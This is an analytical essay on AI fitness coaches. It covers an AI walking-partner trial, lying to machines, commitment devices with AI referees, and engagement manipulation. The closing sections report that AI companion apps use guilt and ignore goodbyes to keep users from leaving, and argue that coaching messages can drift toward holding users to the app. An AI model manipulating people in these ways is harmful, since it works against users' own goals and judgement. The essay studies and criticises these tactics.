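*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* reports a longer trial that compared AI with human partners. Researchers in Lausanne gave 280 students a target of 70,000 steps a week and randomly assigned them to walk alone, with another student, or with an AI partner called Alex. Alex ran on a language model and had a human-looking avatar for some students and a cyborg avatar for others. Everyone knew Alex was AI. Partners could chat and see each other's progress towards the target. If a student and Alex had exchanged no messages for 24 hours, Alex sent one at 1 p.m. Alex also reported its own step count, which the language model invented to give the student a suitable challenge. After three months the researchers ended the partnerships, then counted steps for another three months.

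Students rated social presence about one point higher on a seven-point scale with human partners than with Alex. The article gives two different p-values for the overall difference, one significant and one marginal, but the gap lasted throughout. Students reported a much stronger working bond with Alex, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I feel that Alex appreciates me". They scored this bond at 4.0 to 4.5 with Alex and 2.5 to 2.7 with a human partner.

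Neither advantage led to much walking. Students with human partners walked more than those with the cyborg, both during the three months and afterwards. No other difference between groups was significant in either period, so no kind of partner clearly beat walking alone. Relative to their own starting levels, students with either version of Alex did significantly worse than those walking alone. The article counts this as partial support for its prediction that partners would increase walking, although the effect was in the opposite direction.

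These results are shaky because so many students dropped out. Only 128 of the 280 provided step data for the full six months. Even with all 280, the trial had only a 62 per cent chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so it could easily have missed a benefit from either kind of partner. The significant results could be misleading too if the students who dropped out differed between groups.

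The comparison of bonds is also a little unfair to humans, because the human partners were strangers with no duty to reply. Some pairs never exchanged a message, and one student said they felt stupid for trying hard and getting curt answers. Alex always replied, and did so kindly. A professional coach would reply too, so the trial doesn't show that people bond better with AI than with a human coach.

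Alex's kindness may help explain why a strong bond had so little effect on walking. The researchers note that training on human feedback makes language models warm and agreeable. One student, disappointed with herself for missing her goals, recalled that Alex "understood even if I failed". But if Alex approves of Ruth whether or not she walks, she can't lose its approval by staying at home. The supportive accountability model predicts that a bond strengthens accountability, but it may do so only when the other party can be disappointed.

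This suggests a different version of the sceptical argument, that AI coaches are too easily pleased. Some human coaches are too, and a developer could make an AI coach stricter. But strictness might not be enough. Several students dismissed Alex's step counts because no one had taken the steps, and one said that "deep down there's nothing behind it". They might feel the same about Alex's disappointment.

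The researchers did not measure whether students felt accountable, and Alex was a partner with no particular duty to ask why a student had stayed in. The trial is therefore better evidence about companionship than about coaching. It does show that people can feel attached to software for months without walking more, so a high bond score does not prove that an AI coach is effective.

### Lying to a machine

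If people care less about a machine's judgement, they should be more willing to lie to it. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche tested this in *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018) with 468 students in Zurich. The students tossed a coin ten times at home and earned two Swiss francs for each toss they reported as successful. Some reported to an experimenter by voice call or typed chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

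Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest reports should average 50 per cent successes, so the researchers could estimate how much each group cheated. Suppose a group reports 60 successes in 100 tosses. About 50 tosses must have failed, and the group reported about ten of those as successes, a cheating rate of about 20 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of tosses that people report as successful, the cheating rate is 2*p* − 1.

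The cheating rate was 7.6 per cent among students who called a person and 11.8 per cent among those who typed to one, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 23.4 per cent with the online form and 20.2 per cent with the recorded voice, so a human voice evidently made little difference when no person was on the other end. The University of Michigan School of Information, where Cohn works, reports overall rates of 9 per cent with a person and 22 per cent with a machine.

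The pattern of lies suggests that students were protecting their image. Only 5.5 per cent of honest people would get eight or more successes. Of the students who reported to a person, 8.4 per cent claimed that many, compared with 20.9 per cent of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven successes, which look less suspicious, were about equally common in both groups. In a separate survey, people who imagined taking part said they would care much less about the experimenter's opinion if they reported to the recorded voice.

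This is good evidence for the sceptic's claim that a machine's judgement matters less. It also shows that a person can influence behaviour without asking for an explanation, because the experimenters had promised all the students not to ask about the results. However, the experiments took place in 2013 and 2014, and the recorded voice couldn't understand speech. A coach that can reply "that's the third time this month" might be harder to lie to. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites a later experiment by Biener and Waeber in which people were still more honest with a human than with a chatbot.

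Most AI coaches can check what Ruth tells them, since her phone counts her steps. Protte and Mir Djawadi studied how people behave when lies can be detected. Participants privately saw a random number and earned more for reporting a higher one, but either a human or a machine might check the report and fine them for lying. When people knew how the checking worked, they cheated about as much with the machine as with the human. When the process was unclear, they cheated more with the machine, and tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum.

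An AI coach should therefore explain exactly what it checks, as Mohr and colleagues already recommend for human coaches. The experiment is about avoiding a fine, though. Accurate step counts will stop Ruth from claiming a walk she didn't take, but they won't give her any reason to mind admitting she skipped it.

### Embarrassment and disclosure

The cheating experiments may give a misleading picture of how honest people are with a coach, because the incentives are different. The students in Zurich could earn money by lying about coin tosses. Concern for their image held them back, but less so when they reported to a machine. Ruth gains no money by telling her coach that she walked four times. She might lie because the truth is embarrassing, so if she cares less about her image with software, she may be more honest with it than with a person.

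*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* cites earlier work suggesting that people tell conversational agents more about themselves because the agents don't judge them. Mohr and colleagues noted that people disclose more in text than face to face, but disclosure to another person by text is only indirect evidence about disclosure to software. In the HealthifyMe study, embarrassment may have limited what human coaches could do for heavier users, though the study didn't measure embarrassment. None of this shows that people who disclose more go on to do more.

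Greater honesty from users would help an AI coach give better advice. If Ruth skipped her walks because she was hungover but blames the weather, the coach will suggest a raincoat, which won't help. If she admits the real reason, it can suggest walking on a different day.

Embarrassment may be part of what makes accountability work. People who don't mind telling an app that they skipped a walk won't take the walk just to avoid telling it. Making a coach less intimidating could therefore lead people to report more honestly but weaken its influence on what they do. How intimidating a coach should be probably depends on the person. Someone who avoids the scales out of shame may do better with an AI coach, while someone who knows what to do but keeps putting it off may need to answer to another person.

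People may not choose the coach that would help them most. In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues let new participants choose between calling a person and filling in a form. About half chose each, but the chance of choosing the form rose by about four percentage points for each extra success a participant had reported in an earlier round. Those who reported more successes were more likely to have cheated. If coaching is similar, some people will choose an AI coach because it is easier to make excuses to a machine. Others will choose it because they would otherwise have no coach, like the people in the POWeR trial who withdrew when they learned that someone would call them. A company that compares its AI users with its human-coached users will have trouble telling these two groups of AI users apart.

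### Hard cases

If Ruth's AI coach sends a nurse a summary of her week, she may be accountable to the nurse rather than to the software. The HIV patients in China had a similar arrangement with their pillboxes, and they spoke of a promise to their doctors. The sceptic can accept this, because the software only passes on information. It could still save a lot of human work if the nurse received 200 summaries and phoned only the ten people who were struggling.

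It probably matters whether Ruth expects the nurse to call. In the Zurich experiments, students who reported to a machine cheated more than those who reported to a person, even though a human experimenter greeted them and a human was involved in paying them. But those students knew that nobody would question them, whereas a nurse might question Ruth. The drawback is that Ruth may go back to blaming the weather once she knows a nurse will read what she types.

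Being able to delete an AI coach doesn't by itself stop a user from being answerable to it. Ruth can also dismiss a human coach, and she is accountable to that coach until she does. But leaving a person usually involves some explanation, or at least an awkward silence, and deleting an app involves neither. She can delete it on Saturday night to avoid Sunday's question. Software may also let her wipe its memory or tell it to be nicer, which is rarely possible with people.

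Accountability to an app is therefore likely to fail when Ruth most needs it. It can still help, because many lapses are too small to be worth deleting an app over. If someone goes for a twenty-minute walk because she would rather do that than explain herself or start again with a new coach, the app is effectively holding her to her goal. But a developer can't rely on this when someone has had three bad weeks and wants to forget the whole thing.

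Suppose Ruth has a human coach who stopped reading her log in March. As long as she doesn't know, she may feel as accountable as before, because she still cares about a judgement her coach is no longer making. Her behaviour depends on her belief that a person is paying attention, even though that belief is false. Similarly, students in the job interview experiment put more effort into impressing a recording when they thought it was a person.

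This suggests that human attention itself isn't what makes people feel answerable. A company could therefore make Ruth feel more answerable by passing off its software as a person, but that would be deceptive, and she could find out the first time she asked to meet her coach. An openly artificial coach can't rely on her believing that somebody cares, but it can show that it has processed her log. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or an avatar that signalled awareness of the situation than when they were alone, even though it couldn't intervene. An AI coach could send a similar signal by mentioning on Sunday that Ruth turned back halfway through Thursday's walk. If her human coach responds to the same week with "great job, keep it up", she may begin to wonder whether that coach is paying attention.

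## Commitment devices and who enforces them

Ruth can delete her AI coach on Saturday night to avoid being asked on Sunday about the walks she missed. She would find this harder if the app held $50 of her money and returned it only if she kept to her plan. A deposit like this is a commitment device, an arrangement a person makes now to penalize or prevent a later lapse. It gives software some influence over her even if she feels no guilt about ignoring it.

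Hard commitment devices put money or access at stake, such as a savings account that its owner can't touch until December. Soft devices, such as making a promise or naming a referee to judge whether it was kept, rely on how a person would feel about failing. Many arrangements mix the two. The commitment contract website stickK, for example, lets people stake money and name a referee. Other devices are informal. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) mentions going shopping with a fixed amount of cash and keeping no chocolate in the house.

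Commitment devices resemble ordinary incentives but suit different people. According to *Commitment Lotteries Promote Physical Activity Among Overweight Adults*, incentives are meant for people who lack motivation, while commitment devices are for people who already want to exercise but expect to fail. A commitment device involves accountability only if someone or something hears the person's reasons for a lapse and decides whether to accept them.

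### Why anyone would want one

Economists usually explain the demand for commitment devices by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now. Suppose a walk takes Ruth 6 units of effort and brings her 10 units of health later, and she gives anything in the future half its full weight. On Sunday, when she plans Tuesday's walk, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the walk is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2 to her. On Tuesday evening the effort is immediate and counts in full, so the walk is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 and she skips it.

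A penalty changes this if it makes staying at home worse than walking. It must be greater than 1 if Ruth feels it at once, or greater than 2 if she feels it later, because she gives a later penalty only half its weight.

The same arithmetic applies to embarrassment. A human coach who phones on Sunday asks about Tuesday's walk five days late. An AI coach can ask on Tuesday evening at almost no cost, and because the question comes sooner, it needs to be only half as uncomfortable to have the same effect. This gives software an advantage, provided that people feel some discomfort when it asks.

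Ruth will want a commitment device only if she knows she is biased, and people seem only partly aware of their bias. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,248 members of an American gym and estimated that they gave future payoffs a weight of 0.55 on average but believed they would give them 0.84. Someone with that belief and Ruth's costs would expect Tuesday's walk to be worth −6 + 0.84 × 10 = +2.4, so she would see no need for a penalty and would then stay at home.

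Present bias may not fully explain why people use commitment devices. In the laboratory experiments in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people could commit in advance to a larger reward that took effort or waiting. A model in which people commit to boost their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they commit to guard against weak willpower.

### Savings, cigarettes and gym visits

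*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) tested a savings account that barred withdrawals until customers reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so customers had no financial incentive to give up access to their money. A bank in the Philippines offered it to 710 current and former clients, and 202 of them (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the account than in a control group, a difference equal to 81 per cent of what clients had saved before the experiment.

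Some of that increase may have come from the sales visit. Another group of clients had a visit that encouraged them to save in ordinary accounts, and their average savings rose by 288 pesos less than those of clients assigned to the locked account. This difference was not statistically significant, but the locked account did raise the share of clients whose savings grew at all.

The average also doesn't show how little most customers used the account. A year later, half the accounts held only the minimum opening deposit, and only six of the 62 people who had chosen a target amount had reached it. When accounts reached their chosen date, customers left the money in 109 of 110 of them, which suggests they were content, though leaving it there took no effort.

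*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher device in an experiment with 2,000 smokers in the same region. The same bank offered 781 of them an account where they could deposit their cigarette money for six months. If a urine test then found no nicotine, they got the money back. Otherwise it went to charity. Eighty-three (11 per cent) signed up, depositing an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Two-thirds of them failed the test and lost their money.

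The offer still seems to have helped. In surprise tests after a year, when no deposits were at stake, people who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom 9 to 15 per cent passed. These figures vary with the assumptions made about people who weren't tested.

The people who signed up probably can't account for all of the estimated gain. Only 21 of them passed the later test, or 2.7 per cent of the 781 people offered the account. Even if none of the 21 would have quit without the account, some of the gain must have come from chance or from smokers who turned it down. Giné and colleagues acknowledge that hearing about the account may have made quitting seem more feasible.

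This device also involved human contact, because a bank employee visited most clients every week to collect deposits. When the offer included these visits, 11.9 per cent of people signed up, compared with 4.3 per cent of those who would have had to take their money to a branch. The collector may have saved people a trip, reminded them of their goal or made them embarrassed to smell of smoke. Giné and colleagues could not separate the effects of the money and the visits. In interviews three years later, one woman who had quit said the collector's visits had been a helpful reminder. Another, who worked in a smoky bar, said fear of losing her savings had kept her from smoking, but she started again soon after the first year.

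Deposits look worse than plain rewards. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) enrolled 2,538 employees of CVS Caremark, an American pharmacy company, along with their friends and relatives. Some could earn about $800 by quitting for six months, confirmed by saliva or urine tests. Others could receive a similar total, but $150 of it was their own money, paid as a deposit. Of those offered rewards, 90.0 per cent accepted, compared with 13.7 per cent of those offered deposits. After six months, 15.7 per cent of everyone offered rewards had quit, compared with 10.2 per cent of everyone offered deposits and 6.0 per cent of people offered neither.

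Deposits did worse because so few people accepted them. Of the people who accepted deposits, 52.3 per cent quit, compared with 17.1 per cent of those who accepted rewards. Much of this gap probably arises because smokers willing to risk $150 are likely to be serious about quitting. To allow for this, Halpern and colleagues estimated that, among people who would accept either programme, the quit rate would be 13.2 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 22.8).

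That estimate assumes that people willing to make a deposit already had about nine times other people's odds of quitting. If they had 23 times the odds, the top of the plausible range, the advantage of deposits shrinks to 6.4 points and is no longer statistically significant. If commitment websites such as stickK compare users who stake money with users who don't, the raw difference in success rates can likewise be several times larger than the effect of the stake.

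Halpern and colleagues also tested whether other participants could add pressure. Half the programmes put smokers in groups of six. In one version, each member who quit smoking earned more when others quit too, and the group had an online chat room. In the other, members who quit shared the deposits of those who didn't. Quit rates were similar in the group programmes (13.7 per cent) and the individual ones (12.1 per cent), so being grouped with five strangers online did not seem to make much difference.

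The trial closest to Ruth's situation took place in a company gym. According to Chicago Policy Review's *More Money, More Pounds (Off)*, researchers gave 500 of 1,000 employees free membership and paid them $10 per visit for four weeks. Some employees could then stake their own money on a pledge not to go 14 days without a visit. *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2015) reports that the payments alone had only small lasting effects, but that a change in behaviour was still detectable several years later among people who were also offered the pledge.

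According to John, 12 per cent of people offered this contract took it up, with an average stake of $58, and 63 per cent of those who signed kept their pledge. One visit a fortnight is a modest target, which may be why so many succeeded.

| Experiment | What people put at stake | Signed up | Followed through, of those who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | Access to their savings | 28% | 50% made another deposit |
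| Giné and colleagues | Savings, lost if they smoked | 11% | 34% passed the test |
| Halpern and colleagues | A $150 deposit | 14% | 52% quit for six months |
| Royer and colleagues | A sum they chose | 12% | 63% kept their pledge |

### Who signs up and who pays

In the three health trials, only about one person in eight was willing to stake money. Some of the others presumably thought they didn't need to. But people who know about their bias can also have good reason to decline, because they may fall ill or have to work late and then lose money for a sensible lapse. Carrera and colleagues show that even a modest risk of this can make a contract unappealing. In a simple version of their model, the effort of a visit is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. If the effort outweighs the benefit at least a fifth of the time, nobody who expects to give future payoffs a weight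 of 0.8 or more will want any contract.

More worryingly, many people who do sign up lose money. John ran an experiment with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. She offered half of them an account that required fixed deposits every week or two. Customers who stopped paid a penalty, which they had chosen themselves, to charity. Twenty-seven per cent signed up. By people's target dates, the offer had raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos compared with a control group. A locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues tested raised them by only 148 pesos.

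Yet 55 per cent of the people who signed up for fixed deposits defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most customers either stopped right after the first deposit or finished their plan. John therefore doubts that bad luck was the main cause, because illness and lost work would have interrupted people at every stage. She thinks many customers set their penalties too low.

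Ruth could easily make this mistake. Suppose she thinks she gives future payoffs a weight of 0.55, but the true weight is 0.5. She expects Tuesday's walk to be worth −0.5 on the day, so she sets an immediate penalty of 0.75, which she thinks is enough. On Tuesday the walk is worth −1, so she stays at home and incurs the penalty. Her small misjudgement leaves her 0.75 worse off than if she had stayed at home without the device. John's data fit this explanation. People who were more aware of their bias were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less often.

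John also reviewed earlier experiments. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that supported her work, often more than half of the people who sign up fail to follow through. Its *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (2022) describes an exception, in which workers met their targets 97 per cent of the time. They seem to have used the contracts to stop themselves going home early rather than to achieve more than usual. John notes that the stakes in that experiment were large and the targets cautious.

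However, people who fail are not always worse off. Several smokers who lost their deposits in the Philippines said they had cut down, and a failed attempt to quit may make a later one more likely to succeed.

Signing up is also weak evidence that a person wants to be bound. Carrera and colleagues asked gym members to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 that they would get only if they went at least 12 times in four weeks. The condition could only cost them money, yet 49 per cent chose it. The researchers also offered $80 on condition that people went *fewer* than a set number of times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, depending on the number. About half of the people who committed to going more also committed to going less, and they can't have wanted both as a way of controlling themselves.

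Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudge unfamiliar offers, enjoy saying yes, or assume that anything a researcher offers must be good for them. Even random mistakes can make demand look much higher than it is. If 5 per cent of people really want a contract and everybody has a 10 per cent chance of picking the wrong option, 14 per cent will sign up, about two-thirds of them by mistake. That sign-up rate is close to the one in the health trials, though people are probably more careful with their own money than with $80 from a researcher.

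Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit contract made 3.5 more visits in four weeks. But Carrera and colleagues calculate that people who chose this contract ended up worse off by the equivalent of $18.69 on average, after weighing lost payments and the effort of exercising against the benefits. They also estimate that simply paying members for each visit would raise attendance by the same amount more efficiently. These figures depend on their model of present bias. Brodeur re-ran the analysis on the same data in 2024 and all of the main results held up, which supports the calculations but is not new experimental evidence.

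The way a company presents a device also affects who takes it. In *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 52.9 per cent of pupils took part when enrolled by default and 36.2 per cent when they had to opt in, but taking part did not change their behaviour. *Cancer, obesity, and legitimation of suggested lifestyles* describes an experiment with 619 adults, who chose longer exercise contracts when the form suggested a longer one. A developer could therefore raise sign-ups by changing the form, without helping anybody to exercise.

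An AI coach could give better advice than a form because it has a record of what Ruth has done. If she stakes $2 a walk and has already skipped walks with $5 at stake, it can tell her that $2 probably won't be enough. It may have to be blunt, because showing gym members their past attendance did not meaningfully change how often they expected to go. Carrera and colleagues also had to tell them that members of that gym tended to overestimate their attendance. That warning reduced demand for commitment contracts, so a company that sells them may be reluctant to give such advice.

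### Verifier, referee and enforcer

Someone has to determine whether Ruth walked, decide whether a missed walk counts against her, and take the money if it does. In the Philippine smoking trial, the bank did all three. An AI coach could take over the jobs of verifier, referee and enforcer separately, and it is better suited to some than to others.

Software makes a good verifier when a sensor can measure what the person promised. A phone can count Ruth's steps, and a gym can record when she arrives. A phone can't detect nicotine, so a smoker would still need a chemical test. Even chemical tests are imperfect, since smokers in the Philippines knew the date of the six-month test in advance and could pass by quitting for a few days. Ruth could cheat by lending her phone to a friend who runs. An AI verifier might detect the change in stride, but it doesn't have to be foolproof as long as cheating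 is more trouble than walking.

Enforcing a commitment doesn't require AI, because ordinary payment software can keep a user's deposit after a lapse. It matters more that the user hands over the money before being tempted. A user whose card is charged after each lapse can cancel the card, but deleting the app won't recover $50 it already holds.

Who receives the forfeited money also matters. John sent the penalties to charity because many people distrusted banks and might have seen the account as a way to take their savings. Her review includes a study of commercial weight-loss bets, where only 20 per cent of people won their bets and the average stake was $143. If a company keeps the stakes, it profits when customers fail, so it has a reason to accept targets that are too ambitious. Giving the money to charity removes that reason.

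A conversational AI seems most promising as a referee, because refereeing involves judgement. Under the bank's rule in the smoking trial, only a completely clear test counted as a pass. One client's test strip turned blue, a colour that wasn't on the scale, probably because of a tuberculosis drug. The bank gave the money back, whereas a system that applied the rule mechanically would have kept it.

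A referee can also be flexible within narrow limits. In the savings experiment, clients could withdraw their money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if they produced a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. An AI referee could consider many more reasons, at any hour and at very little cost. This might attract people who now refuse commitment devices for fear of paying when they are ill, but it would also give users a chance to argue their way out of a commitment.

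### A referee who can be talked round

Suppose Ruth's penalty for staying at home is 3, she feels it at once, and her AI referee waives it for a share *f* of her lapses. Her expected penalty is then 3 × (1 − *f*). This has to be greater than 1 to make her go out, so the device fails once the referee waives more than two penalties in three. If the app applies the penalties at the end of the month, Ruth gives them only half their weight, and the device fails once the referee waives more than one in three.

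A larger stake can make up for some leniency. A referee who forgives half of all lapses needs an immediate penalty greater than 2, and one who forgives nine in ten needs a penalty greater than 10. But this works only if Ruth can't predict when she will be forgiven. If she finds out that the referee always accepts a headache as an excuse, she will claim one every Tuesday, however large the stake.

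Repeated requests could be just as damaging. If a referee that seems strict grants only 30 per cent of requests, but Ruth can ask again after each refusal with the same chance, she will get her way 66 per cent of the time within three attempts and 76 per cent within four. With a penalty of 3, allowing a fourth attempt is enough to make the device fail. A friend acting as referee would probably lose patience before then, but software would keep considering her appeals unless its developers limited the number.

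The unpleasantness of asking to be let off also deters lapses. Suppose pleading with a friend embarrasses Ruth enough to count as a loss of 0.5, whatever the friend decides. The expected penalty then has to supply only the other 0.5 of the deterrent, so the device works as long as the friend forgives no more than five lapses in six. If she feels no embarrassment in front of software, an AI referee has to be stricter than a human one to have the same effect.

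An AI referee may be more lenient. The AI partner in the Lausanne walking trial was very forgiving, but nobody had asked it to rule on excuses or protect a deposit, so the trial doesn't show what share of lapses a model with strict instructions would excuse.

A developer could measure how often an AI referee accepts invented excuses before anybody stakes money. Testers would give it a mixture of genuine and invented excuses, keep arguing after each refusal, and count how many of each kind it accepted. They should put the same excuses to human referees, because friends can be lenient too. The important number is the share of invented excuses that succeed after several attempts, since users will discover this once they have used the app for a while.

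The developer also has to consider genuine excuses that the referee rejects. Suppose Ruth is ill for one planned walk in five and should stay at home. When she plans ahead, she values each walk she takes at 2 and counts each penalty of 3 as a loss of 1.5. With a perfect referee, who forgives only illness, the device is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 per planned walk. With one who forgives nothing, it is worth 1.6 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.3. With one who forgives everything, it is worth nothing, because she never walks. In this example, too much leniency does far more harm than too much strictness. The calculation leaves out the chance that being penalised for illness will annoy Ruth so much that she never signs up again.

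One way to limit leniency is to give the coach that talks to Ruth no power to return her money. However kind the coach was, refunds would depend on rules she had agreed to in advance, perhaps with two free passes a month and an exception for illness with a doctor's note. But documents offer less protection than they did in the savings experiment, because AI has made convincing hospital bills much easier to forge.

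Ruth might also try to change the goal instead of making an excuse. If she can persuade the coach on Tuesday evening that two walks a week are enough, she escapes the penalty. The developer could prevent this by making every change take effect a week later. Ruth would then be deciding about next Tuesday's walk, which is worth +2 to her a week ahead, so she would have no reason to cancel it. If she still wanted a lower target, that would be good evidence that the old one was wrong.

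The remaining disputes could go to a person. People in the Zurich coin-tossing experiments lied less to a human than to a machine, so requiring Ruth to phone somebody to get her money back might discourage invented excuses more than genuine ones. Few users would need to call in any given week, and some would go for a walk to avoid calling.

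## When accountability turns into engagement manipulation

Having to phone somebody to get her deposit back helps Ruth keep a promise she made to herself, while having to phone somebody to cancel her subscription mainly helps the company hold on to her money. The two calls may feel much the same to her on the evening she wants to stop.

Engagement manipulation is influence that keeps a person using a product by bypassing or overriding their own judgement and aims. The definition has to leave room for pressure, because many people want a coach to press them. Steering can't be what makes a strategy manipulative, since Ruth hired a coach to steer her towards walks she might not otherwise take. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines "dark patterns" in chatbots as manipulative or deceptive strategies that steer people towards beliefs, decisions or behaviour "they might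 not otherwise adopt", but it comes closer to what makes them manipulative when it describes them as predictably shifting people away from their stated or reasonably inferred interests.

They also look at the effect on the user, regardless of what the developer intended. That makes sense for language models, which can learn manipulative behavior in training without anyone planning it.

### Four tests

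To tell engagement manipulation from the pressure Ruth wants, it helps to ask whose goal the pressure serves, whether she agreed to it, whether it would still work if she were told about it, and whether she can easily leave.

Most messages from an AI coach serve both Ruth's goal and the company's, so the app is best judged by what it does when the two conflict. Suppose she goes for her Tuesday walk but doesn't open the app. If it still sends a message saying that it hasn't seen her today, the message is about her use of the app rather than her walking.

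A user has to agree to the particular kind of pressure the app uses. Ruth may have allowed notifications when she installed the app, but that doesn't mean she agreed to hear that her coach is lonely. Her agreement can also go out of date, because she may want a nightly reminder in January and find it irritating by June.

For the disclosure test, we can imagine that the app printed its reason under each message. "You asked us to check on Tuesdays" would bother nobody. "People who get this message are less likely to cancel" might well bother Ruth, and the message might stop working. Checking for complaints isn't enough, because users often don't notice manipulation. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. Participants readily spotted sexual role-play or a commercial agenda, but they often missed flattery or took it for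 ordinary politeness. A few recognised a tactic and liked it anyway. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person can knowingly enjoy an app's flattery with her judgement intact.

Commitment devices complicate the question of leaving because a deposit is meant to make quitting costly. But Ruth chose that cost and the date it ends. A fair version of the test requires leaving to be no harder than she decided in advance to make it.

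### Four things an AI coach might do

The table applies the tests to a missed-workout message, a streak (a count of the days in a row the user did something), a guilt appeal, and a check-in after Ruth has met her goal.

| | Serves her goal? | Agreed to? | Survives disclosure? | Easy to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-workout message | Yes, if it follows a missed walk and not an unopened app | If she asked for it | Yes | If she can switch it off |
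| Streak | If it counts what she planned | If she turned it on | Usually | Less so as it grows |
| Guilt appeal | Rarely | Almost never | No | No, since it targets people who are leaving |
| Check-in after the goal is met | If she wants help keeping it up | Only if the app asks again | If it gives its reason | If one reply ends it |

The missed-workout message is ordinary accountability, but its wording can still go wrong if it focuses on the company's goal of getting Ruth to log in ("you haven't logged in for three days") instead of her own plan ("you planned a walk today, do you want to move it?").

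A streak's usefulness depends on what it counts. Ruth plans to walk four times a week, so a streak that requires her to open the app every day makes her log in on three days when she has no walk planned. A streak that counts weeks with four walks would fit her plan. Even then, a long streak makes the app harder to leave if closing the account erases the record, and a company that charges users to repair broken streaks earns money from their lapses.

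Guilt appeals fail most clearly. An analysis for the California Legislature describes chatbots that message inactive users to say "I miss you". The message works only if the user half-believes she has hurt the software's feelings, so it would stop working if it were explained honestly. Guilt still has a place in coaching. "You told me on Sunday that you'd go" may also make Ruth feel guilty, but about a promise she really made. This difference limits how far a developer can go in making an AI coach harder to please. The coach can tell Ruth that she has fallen short of her plan for two weeks running, but if it says she has let it down, it makes a claim about its feelings that the developer probably can't defend.

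Check-ins after a user succeeds are the hardest to judge. Suppose Ruth has walked four times a week for three months. Mohr and colleagues' model predicts that further check-ins may now feel like control, but some people relapse when support ends, so stopping abruptly could also be wrong. The developer can have the app ask her whether she wants to keep the check-ins, have them less often or stop them. An app that congratulates her and immediately proposes five walks a week is more suspicious, because she can never finish if each success automatically produces a new target.

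### The drift argument

Few developers set out to build an AI coach that manipulates people. The worry is that a coach could become manipulative through a series of small and reasonable-looking improvements:

1. The company's revenue depends on keeping its users.
2. Check-ins help people reach their goals, and they also bring people back to the app.
3. When the company improves its check-ins by trial and error, it keeps the ones that prolong use.
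4. Nothing in the record of use shows when people's goals suffer.
5. Therefore the check-ins will drift towards holding people to the app, even at the expense of their goals.

The incentive to keep users engaged depends on the business model. A company that sells advertising in its app earns more from every extra minute, so it has a reason to prolong each conversation. A company that sells subscriptions gets the same fee whether Ruth opens the app daily or never, and if the app runs on a language model, each reply costs the company money. It needs her to renew, so any manipulation is more likely to appear when she tries to cancel. If an insurer or employer pays, the incentive depends on the contract, and a contract that pays for each "active user" again gives the company a reason to keep people using the app.

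A subscription company can earn less when its coach succeeds. Suppose Ruth pays $10 a month. If the coach gets her walking on her own within four months and she leaves, the company earns $40. If it keeps her dependent on reminders for a year, it earns $120. Her success would have to bring in two more customers like her to make up the difference. That could happen, since people recommend things that worked, but the company would have to be willing to wait.

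Because check-ins serve both accountability and engagement, the drift toward manipulation would be hard to see at first. People who use a health app more often tend to do better, as the heaviest users of Sweetch did, and a company can sincerely, and often correctly, take that as proof that use is good for them. Most people abandon health apps within weeks, and many of them presumably abandon the goal as well, so a message that brings them back may help them. Later, when the easy improvements are gone or the user no longer needs help, check-ins can keep someone using the app without doing them any good.

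Suppose the company tests two Sunday messages. One is "How did your four walks go?" The other is "I noticed something about your week. Open the app to find out." After the plain question, 40 per cent of people open the app and they average 3.1 walks the following week. After the teaser, 55 per cent open it and they average 3.0 walks. If the company picks the message that gets more people to open the app, it will pick the teaser without anyone having decided to manipulate users.

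Even if the company also compared walks, it might still drop the plain question. It needs only about 170 users per message for a good chance of detecting the difference in opens, but about 3,500 for the difference in walks, assuming the number of weekly walks typically varies by about 1.5 from person to person. With a few hundred users in each group, it would see a clear gain in engagement and no statistically significant drop in walks. If it ran a test like this every week for a year, the small undetected losses could add up.

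The weakest premise is that nothing corrects the drift, because people who are annoyed or failing tend to leave, and the company can see that they have left. But people who succeed leave too, and login records don't distinguish them from people who gave up. A company that treats every departure as a failure is therefore training its coach to prevent both kinds. An AI coach could do better if the company let it use step counts, which it often has and which would tell the two groups apart.

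### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

The most direct evidence that conversational software uses such tactics comes from AI companions, apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users did so in only 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations, though the share passed half in the longest ones.

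The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 farewells each. A language model played the user through four exchanges, then sent a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, which included suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, ignoring the goodbye, and implying that the user couldn't go without permission.

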